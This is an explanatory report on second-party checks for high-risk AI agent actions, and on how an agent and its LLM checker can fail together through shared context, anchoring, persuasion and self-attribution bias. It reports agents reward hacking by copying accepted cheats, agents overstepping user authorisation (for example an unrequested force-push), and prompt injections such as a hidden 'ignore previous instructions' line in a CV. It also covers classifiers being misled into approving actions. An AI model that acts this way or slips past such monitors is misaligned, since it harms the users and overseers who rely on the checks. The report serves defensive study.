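# Corroborating high-risk AI agent actions from outside the agent's context, and measuring whether agent and checker fail together

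## What it means for a second party to corroborate an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as searching files, sending email, editing databases and paying invoices. Most of these actions are easy to undo, but for those that are not, an organisation can require a second party to confirm the action before it runs. That party may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, and is called a reviewer, approver, judge, gate or verifier, among other names, in the literature. In this report, *corroborator* covers all of these, and *originator* means the agent that proposes the action.

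A corroborator that approves every harmful action the originator wrongly proposes adds delay and cost but no safety. This can happen even if the corroborator does well when tested alone, so people who build such checks need to know how often the two parties fail on the same actions, as well as how often each one fails.

### How an agent acts, and what can redirect it

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, such as "send payment" with a payee, an amount and an account number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that other code, not the model, carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes this cycle as plan, act, observe and repeat, and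 calls the software that runs it the *harness*. Because the harness sits between the request and the operation, it can hold the request for approval.

The model's *context* is all the input it has when it chooses an action: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, files, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier text. Its only other source of information about the case is its training. After an hour's work, an agent's context may contain dozens of emails and web pages, many by people its operator has never met.

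This opens the way to *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that prevent the database from treating a user's input as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. Developers can mark the untrusted parts of the context or train the model to give them less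 weight, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. If the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

Agents can also propose harmful actions with no attacker involved. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes an agent tasked with keeping a system running without interruption that might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

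### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose a company's agent handles supplier invoices. It receives an email that appears to come from a longtime supplier, with a $40,000 invoice and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent matches the invoice to a purchase order and writes a tool call to pay it. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) treats a payment like this as a set of fields (payee, amount, account) and has a separate certifier decide on each one. The payment runs only if the certifier admits every field. Checking each field makes sense here because the payee and amount may be correct while the account belongs to a thief.

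The harness does not run the call yet, because the company requires confirmation for payments to unfamiliar accounts. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives a similar example. The agent pays routine invoices within a limit it has been granted, but its proposal to pay a new, higher-value vendor goes to a separate path, where a person must approve that exact transaction biometrically.

In this company the corroborator is the finance manager. She calls the supplier at the phone number in the company's own records and asks about the new account. If she approves, the harness runs the payment and the bank's confirmation enters the agent's context. If she refuses, no money moves and the refusal enters the context instead. The agent then reports back or proposes something else. What a corroborator can see before deciding matters a good deal, and it varies between deployed systems.

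If a fraudster wrote the email, the payment is a harmful action, and a checker that lets a harmful action through commits a *miss*. The originator also counts as a checker because it could have stopped at the change of bank, so it missed when it proposed the payment. If the manager approves the payment too, the result is a *joint miss*, a harmful action that every checker lets through. If the supplier really has moved banks, the payment is harmless. A checker that blocks a harmless action raises a *false alarm*, and here the supplier has to wait for its money.

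The manager is also a *principal*, a party with its own identity and its own authority to approve or refuse. Reid and colleagues reserve this word for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate wants developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. A program can be a principal in the broader sense, provided that it holds its own credentials and that nobody can obtain its approval merely by controlling the originator.

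Two kinds of automated corroborator come up often. An *LLM judge* is a language model asked for a verdict on an action or an answer. It can weigh an unusual case that nobody planned for, but because it reads text, prompt injection can affect it too. A *rule layer* is a fixed program, with no language model in it, that allows or blocks actions by matching patterns, such as a rule that blocks every payment to an account missing from an approved list. Hidden instructions cannot change how such a rule works, but they can still steer the originator towards an action that the rule permits, and a rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. David C nonetheless advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He is wary of filters that search incoming text for known bad phrases, because an attacker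 can always rephrase.

### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for a second check is that miss rates multiply. In an invented example, two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If the second catches 90% of the actions the first misses, only 1% of harmful actions (10% of 10%) get past both. A third checker that catches 90% of what the first two miss would lower the rate to 0.1%.

The hidden step is the assumption that the second checker does as well on the first one's misses as it does on harmful actions in general. Probability theory gives the joint rate without that assumption:

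P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Only when the two checkers fail independently does the last term equal the second checker's ordinary miss rate. The 1% is therefore a prediction, the *independence product*, and it may be wrong in either direction. Consider 1,000 harmful actions, of which the first checker misses 100:

| How the misses overlap | Second checker's misses among the first's 100 | Second checker's misses among the other 900 | Joint miss rate |
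|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| Half overlap | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| Complete overlap | 100 | 0 | 10% |

In every row the second checker misses 100 of 1,000 actions, so testing it alone would give the same 10% miss rate. In the last row it stops nothing that the first checker let through, so the overall miss rate is the same as with one checker. To tell the rows apart, an evaluator has to run both checkers on the same harmful actions and count the actions that both miss.

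*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives the same range for an AI system and its AI auditor. If each misses a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is p² when their misses are uncorrelated and rises to p when they are perfectly correlated. The formula leaves out the top row of the table, where each checker catches the faults the other misses. That case is possible in principle, but nobody should assume it without measuring.

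The main concern for an originator and its corroborator is the conditional term, the probability that the corroborator fails given that the originator has failed. Apart from any that the originator proposes to test whether they get through, the only harmful actions the corroborator sees are those the originator failed to catch. These cases are selected for emails convincing enough, or situations confusing enough, to have produced a bad proposal. A judge that recognises 90% of forged invoices in general may recognise far fewer of those that fooled a similarly built agent.

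### Context, model and authority

Two parties can be distinct without being independent. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) makes this point about sources of evidence, which strengthen one another when they do not share a failure mode. An originator and a corroborator can share three things, and it helps to distinguish these because separating the parties in one respect does not separate them in the other two.

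The agent and the corroborator may share *context*. If the corroborator reads the agent's whole conversation, it reads the forged email, any instructions hidden in it, and the agent's own remark that the change of bank looks legitimate. The remark adds no evidence, because the agent based it on the email. For this reason, in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, a copy inherits the root of its source, and the certifier does not count it as independent evidence.

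The agent and its checker may share a *model*. Two sessions of the same model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the model gives too much weight to a letter on headed paper, both sessions will do so, even if neither sees what the other wrote. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that using the acting model as the only judge produces correlated error, and that such a judge has an incentive to rationalise what it has already done.

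The two may also share *authority*. A corroborator that runs under the originator's login, or that the originator can configure or switch off, gives little protection once an attacker has redirected the originator. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a paper on agents that write software, Sion and April (2026) require that the builder's control loop not invoke, configure or terminate the verifier, and ask that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success.

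A fresh session of the same model changes only the first of these. It starts without the originator's conversation, but it uses the same model and, unless someone arranges otherwise, the same credentials. Even the separation of context is easily lost. Sion and April point out that a second agent can inherit the first one's misreading, for instance by reading its code, rationale or tests.

A fresh context alone can still help. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier in a fresh context detected more of 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did, and using a verifier from another provider did not increase detection further. The task was software testing, and the builder's programs were correct to begin with, but its tests did not cover some subtle interactions. A fresh context is well suited to catching such omissions, but it is less clearly a remedy for a forged invoice that would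 fool any session of the same model.

A human corroborator does not share the agent's model and usually has different authority. But if the finance manager sees only the agent's summary, she may be relying on the same false context, in which case her approval rests indirectly on the fraudster's email. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The technical components include tools, guardrails and hosting as well as the model. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a separate organisation with a separate model still gets the bottom grade if its evidence is the agent's own account of what it did.

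Human institutions have long used second parties in this way. The two-person rule, used in handling nuclear weapons, forbids anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. In accounting, separation of duties means that the clerk who enters a payment may not also approve it. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend this practice to agents, but they note that its assumption that the two parties differ does not carry over. Two employees bring different training and memories to a decision, even when they work from the same file. Many instances of an agent can come from a single specification, and a flaw in it then appears in all of them. An organisation that gives the clerk's role to one instance and the approver's role to another can therefore comply with the rule while losing much of the protection it provides.

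### Which actions get a second check

A *high-risk action* is one whose harm is large or hard to undo, and the standard examples are payments, deletions and permission changes. The Australian Signals Directorate adds system resets and traffic that leaves the organisation's network, and says any request to delete logs or audit records should wait for a human. It advises organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a human must approve. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by both several agents and a human for high stakes. Reid and colleagues would also send a reviewer actions that are novel or in which the system has low confidence, and leave low-risk, reversible actions to an automated policy.

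One reason not to check every action is that people cannot keep up. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to over-trust the system, or who face so many requests that they approve by reflex. A reflexive approval still appears in the log as a second check. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it.

False alarms also limit an automated corroborator, even though it does not tire. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and that a judge misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 2% of harmless ones. Each day it stops 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, or about 22 false alarms for each harmful action caught. Someone must review each blocked action, or the work stops. If the company sends the judge only the 200 riskiest actions,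 and all 10 harmful ones are among them, the judge still catches 9 and raises only about 4 false alarms.

Corroborating only high-risk actions relies on the company's rules to identify them. A harmful action that the rules class as routine never reaches the corroborator, and a fraudster who knows the payment limit can avoid the check by sending several invoices, each just below it.

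## How shared context makes the agent and its checker fail together

Suppose the company in the invoice example replaces its finance manager with an LLM judge. When the agent proposes the $40,000 payment, the harness sends the judge the agent's whole conversation and asks whether to run the tool call. That conversation includes the forged email, a log entry showing that the company approved a smaller payment to the same new account last week, the agent's remark that the change of bank looks legitimate, and the tool call itself, presented as something the assistant wrote.

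Any of these can lead the judge to approve. The email supplies false evidence, the log supplies a verdict to follow, the remark supplies an argument, and the layout may cause the model to treat the payment as its own work. Removing one leaves the others in place, and each can make the corroborator more likely to miss what the originator missed.

### False material that both parties read

If the forgery is good enough, everything in the context fits a fraudulent change of bank as well as a genuine one. It follows logically that no judge, however capable, can tell the two cases apart from that context alone. It can only approve both or refuse both. Using a different model as the judge doesn't help, because it would lack the same information.

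Most forgeries have flaws, such as a sender's domain that is one letter off, and a second reader may notice one that the first missed. Hidden text that tells an agent to pay an invoice won't necessarily make a judge approve the payment, but an attacker who expects a judge can include instructions for it too.

Avoiding this failure requires evidence from outside the shared context, such as the supplier's phone number in the company's own records, which a judge with tools could look up. But agents seem not to seek such evidence unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked together on behalf of different principals. Each agent had its own container, documents, tools and credentials, and the tasks ranged from legal work to security incidents and contract negotiation. No agent fetched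 a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes rerun a calculation. In one run, a lead agent accepted website text that a peer had quoted to it and filed its report with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although all four outlets had reached it through that same peer.

The finding concerns what these agents did on their own initiative while trying to finish a task. A corroborator explicitly told to consult the supplier record might well do so. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the protocol has to perform the check if nobody else will. Their study does not report how often two parties miss the same harmful action, so how much this channel weakens corroboration in practice, except in the case of the perfect forgery, remains open to argument.

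### A verdict already on the record

The log entry's only evidence about the new account is that somebody approved it once, but it may still make the judge more likely to approve again. Psychologists call this general tendency *anchoring*, where an early judgement or number shifts later ones towards itself.

The largest experiments on visible precedent among agents concern cheating at programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer. Most of the 17 experiments used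 one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file listing their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose file listed only honest work.

A teammate's cheat, however, both signals that cheating is tolerated and shows how to do it. A corroborator only has to approve or refuse, so it has no use for the method, but the signal might carry over. To isolate the signal, Vaid kept the code in the record the same and changed only how the record described it. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label. Adding one line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied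 the cheat after the reversal.

In another pair of experiments, agents saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, then worked on a second problem whose record was empty. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over in a fresh session with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model was the same throughout, so most of the carry-over depended on the conversation.

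This evidence concerns agents doing work, and approving a bad action may differ from committing one. In one experiment, Vaid added a reviewer, an instance of the same model that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated anyway. So a model that readily copies a cheat can still recognise one when its job is to judge. The experiment did not vary whether the reviewer had seen earlier cheats accepted, as a judge reading an approval log would have.

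Models also differ in how often they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which a slightly older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy more may depend on the setting. There is causal evidence that recorded verdicts have large effects on what agents do, but only indirect evidence that they affect what corroborators approve.

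### The originator's explanation

An agent usually explains the action it proposes. Before the tool call, it may write that the new account details match the letterhead, that the purchase order is valid, and that the supplier has a long history with the company. All three statements can be true even if the account belongs to a thief. A judge that reads them can be misled by the agent's argument for approval as well as by the email that prompted the action.

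Language models' tendency to agree with people, called *sycophancy*, is one reason to expect an agent and a checker that share context to fail together. Models learn this tendency because developers train them partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) lists sycophancy among the reasons for reviewing work outside the session that produced it, but does not measure its effect.

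Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a case in which a well-placed agent's mistaken statement spread to its peers. The agent's browser tool was switched off, and it told the others that it had no web access, although it could have retrieved pages with a shell script. It gave no argument for the claim, but its peers accepted it and stopped trying.

The one controlled comparison suggests otherwise. In a version of Vaid's experiment where the record carried no labels, the teammate who had cheated sometimes posted a chat message endorsing the approach. Agents cheated about equally often with the message (53 of 84) and without it (54 of 84), so the endorsement added nothing to what they had already taken from the code. The rate had room to rise, and messages could influence these agents, since a warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 18 of 84.

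A chat message endorsing a cheat is a weaker test of persuasion than a tailored explanation from an agent that has spent an hour on the task, and the readers were again workers, not corroborators. Some designers withhold the agent's reasoning from the corroborator because it might be persuasive. Such persuasion is plausible, but the experiments described here do not measure how much it adds to a corroborator's misses.

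### Text in the model's own turn

Chat models read their context as a sequence of user turns and assistant turns, where the assistant is the model itself. When the harness appends a question for the judge to the end of the agent's conversation, the proposed payment is in an assistant turn. If the judge and the agent run on the same model, the judge is in effect rating something it has just written.

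To measure how shared context affects a model's ratings, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the correctness or risk of code patches and tool-use actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user turn in a new context. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in a later turn of the same conversation. The action was the same each time, so any difference in rating came from the presentation.

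For code patches, the tests that came with each problem showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Random ratings would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the baseline layout, 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn and 0.89 when it rated them in the same response. The score fell mainly because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

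The experiment closest to a corroborator's situation used prompt injection. The team planted comments in code repositories, written to look like notes from the maintainer, that steered the model towards insecure code. They kept only the cases where the model had followed the comment, then asked it whether to approve the patch. The approval rate therefore directly measures the conditional term in the multiplication argument, which is the probability that the checker fails given that the agent has failed. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the patch appeared in the model's own turn as in the baseline. In the email tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 0 in its own.

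The position of the text in the conversation affected a model's ratings more than statements about who wrote it. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch itself, or that another model had, usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect of position was strongest when the model really had generated the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 even in the layouts that imitated its own output. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on examples it didn't generate will therefore tend to overrate it.

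An earlier and much-cited result concerns correction instead of rating. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took wrong answers, such as "the answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 makes, and placed each one either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model then continued, and Tsui counted how often it arrived at the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn) ÷ (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

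A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models did not lack the knowledge to fix their errors, since they could fix the same errors when a user made them. Appending the word "Wait" to the faulty text cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which supports this interpretation.

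The 64.5% figure comes from models that answer straight away, so it should not be applied to current agents. Most of these run on *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own errors better than the user's. The difference is probably due to training data. The transcripts used to train reasoning models contain many examples of somebody catching a mistake halfway, which are almost absent from ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning transcripts reduced its blind spot by 76%.

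The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They missed the rest either because they did not know better or for some other reason that changing the turn does not affect. For an agent's own mistakes, this result is a more realistic guide than the 64.5% to what a new context can achieve.

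However, reasoning does not seem to eliminate lenient rating. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models as well, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to correct itself while solving a problem and still rate a finished action too leniently when asked afterwards.

A model's leniency towards its own turn is the best measured of these channels and the easiest to close. Khullar and colleagues recommend that the harness copy the proposed action into a new context and present it in the user's turn. This costs more because the provider cannot reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. The tasks in their study were short and simple, so it is unknown how large the bias grows over a long agent session.

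### Reviewing in a fresh session

Moving the review to a new session with only the finished work removes the log, the explanation and the assistant turn. Song tested how much that helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each.

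The outcome measure is the *F1 score*, which combines two things one wants from a reviewer. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports four problems in an artifact with five planted errors, and two of the reports are correct, the reviewer's precision is 50% and recall is 40%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 44%. It stays close to the lower number, so a reviewer cannot score well by reporting every possible problem.

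| Review condition | What the reviewing session had | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Self-review | The full production history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Fresh session with the request | The artifact and the prompt that produced it | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
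| Second self-review | The full history and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The fresh session beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It led a single self-review by 1.5 points, but a gap at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.26). The difference between it and the fresh session that also saw the request fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

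The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session had significant leads over all three alternatives, based on the first run alone. It also stated that the ranking held in every run, but the fresh session came first only in run 1. While reusing the records for later work, Song found that 92% of the problem descriptions in the third self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output, so the revised version drops the run. That run had an unusually low score of 19.4%, and including it would make the fresh session's lead over a single self-review significant (p = 0.043). The other runs are also unverified because their original output is missing, though there is no specific evidence against them.

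Language also confounds the surviving result. Both kinds of self-review were in Korean, following the conversation, while the fresh sessions answered in English. English may help the model reason, which would favor the fresh sessions. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

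A second look in the same conversation still seems to add more noise than insight, and it is better done outside that conversation. It is unsettled whether a fresh session beats a single careful self-review for this kind of work. Sion and April's verifier found more planted faults than the builder's own tests did, but it was writing new tests rather than reading a finished text. Planted errors may also make self-review look better than it is, because the self-reviewing session was not judging mistakes it had made and overlooked. Khullar and colleagues found that a model was most lenient in those cases.

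The experiment cannot show how much each channel contributed, because the fresh session removed the history, the reasoning and the assistant turn together. Leniency is the only channel that has been isolated in approval decisions. The pull of an earlier verdict has been isolated just as carefully, but in agents deciding how to do their own work, and the evidence for persuasion still comes mainly from research on sycophancy. A fresh session does not protect against shared false material unless someone also changes the information given to that session.

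### Blind and primed checks by people

Professions that rely on second opinions have long faced the same problem. In *blind verification* of fingerprints, a second examiner compares the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. A Miami-Dade Police Department study, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff's *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested examiners under both biased and unbiased conditions. When independent reviewers verified the decisions, examiners made no false identifications and missed 3% of true matches, according to the US National Institute of Justice's summary, *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* The summary also describes examiners as remarkably accurate without a second opinion, so these low error rates don't show how much the reviewers' independence helped.

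Hospital double-checks provide more data on what happens when a checker isn't fully independent. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In an *independent* double-check, each nurse works through the order separately. In a *primed* one, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. A judge that reads the agent's conclusion before forming its own is primed in the same way.

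Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied almost every time, so an auditor looking only at signatures would have seen a second check on nearly all of these doses. But 3,296 of the checks (92.5%) were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only 36 (1.0%) were independent. These required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

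Errors were less common when nurses chose to do an optional double-check (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because something looks odd gets a more attentive one, but an observational study can't settle that. It also can't show whether the mandatory checks would have worked better if they had been independent, because 36 cases are far too few to compare. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found only three studies that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones. None analysed error rates separately for each kind, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), yet that paper elsewhere cites the same review to support the claim that independent checks catch more dosing errors.

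Estimates of how much an independent check helps vary widely. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 1998 study by Campbell and colleagues in which an independent check caught 95% of dispensing errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised simulation trial with 82 nurses, found a much smaller benefit. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of planted errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from the second check.

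The trial's figures also provide a rough test of the multiplication argument. A single nurse missed 33.7% of errors. If two such nurses failed independently, both would miss about 11% (0.337 × 0.337), but the pairs missed 22%, roughly twice as many. These nurses had not primed each other, so priming can't explain the excess. Some errors may be hard for anybody to spot. The trial also found *social loafing*, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. The 11% benchmark is therefore too low, because each nurse probably checked somewhat less well in a pair than alone.

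## What the corroborator is shown

A review in a fresh session starts with an empty context, so the designer has to choose what to put in it. If the judge in the invoice example gets the whole conversation, it also gets the forged email and the agent's argument for paying. The tool call alone contains neither, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company asked for the payment. The designer needs to leave out what misled the originator while keeping the evidence of what the user authorised. Anthropic and OpenAI have described different ways of doing this for their coding agents.

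### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some turned them off. In 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model, the *classifier*, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

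Fixed rules allow many actions without sending them to the classifier. These are actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's prose so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, such as by claiming the user implicitly agreed to it earlier. It also strips out tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive there. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the classifier doesn't see the file, but it sees a command that sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned,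 which is reason enough to block it.

This design also prevents the classifier from checking where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never gave, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to sway the classifier. The test added both kinds of material together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, leaving only tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things the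 user had plainly asked for.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If that verdict is to block, the same model processes the same input again and reasons at length before deciding. This saves money because most actions pass this fast first check and need no reasoning.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
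|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only if both the filter and the reasoning stage would block it, so adding the reasoning stage can only raise the miss rate. The multiplication argument assumes that either check can block an action alone, in which case a second check can only lower the miss rate. The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

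Anthropic treats the 17% as the figure that matters most. It is also the least certain, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted a loosely related remark as consent. For instance, a user asks the agent to clean up a *pull request* (a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the existing history, though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. The classifier can also mistake an earlier approval of a similar action for consent, which is the anchoring problem again. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's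 instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the gains.

Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To lift a block, the user must say which action may run and mention the detail that makes it risky, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. A model still has to judge whether a message meets the standard.

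### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is separate because the main agent was trained to finish tasks and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

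The reviewer gets more than Anthropic's classifier does, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation and Anthropic's current documentation show:

| Material | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
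| Evidence from outside the transcript | A few facts supplied by the harness | Its own read-only checks, which it rarely runs |

Auto-review therefore shows its reviewer the agent's explanations and tool outputs, both of which auto mode withholds. The benefit is that the reviewer can often see where a job number came from.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, and it approved 713. After four of the seven refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

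The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved. This measures false alarms only if those users were right. OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code or stealing data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when injections that delete or tamper with data are included, though OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm was minor.

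OpenAI's reviewer missed 10% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but this difference doesn't show that a reviewer works better when it is shown more. One company used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, and the models and rules also differed. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

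Anthropic later paid a third party, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with all checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost no agent failures to catch.

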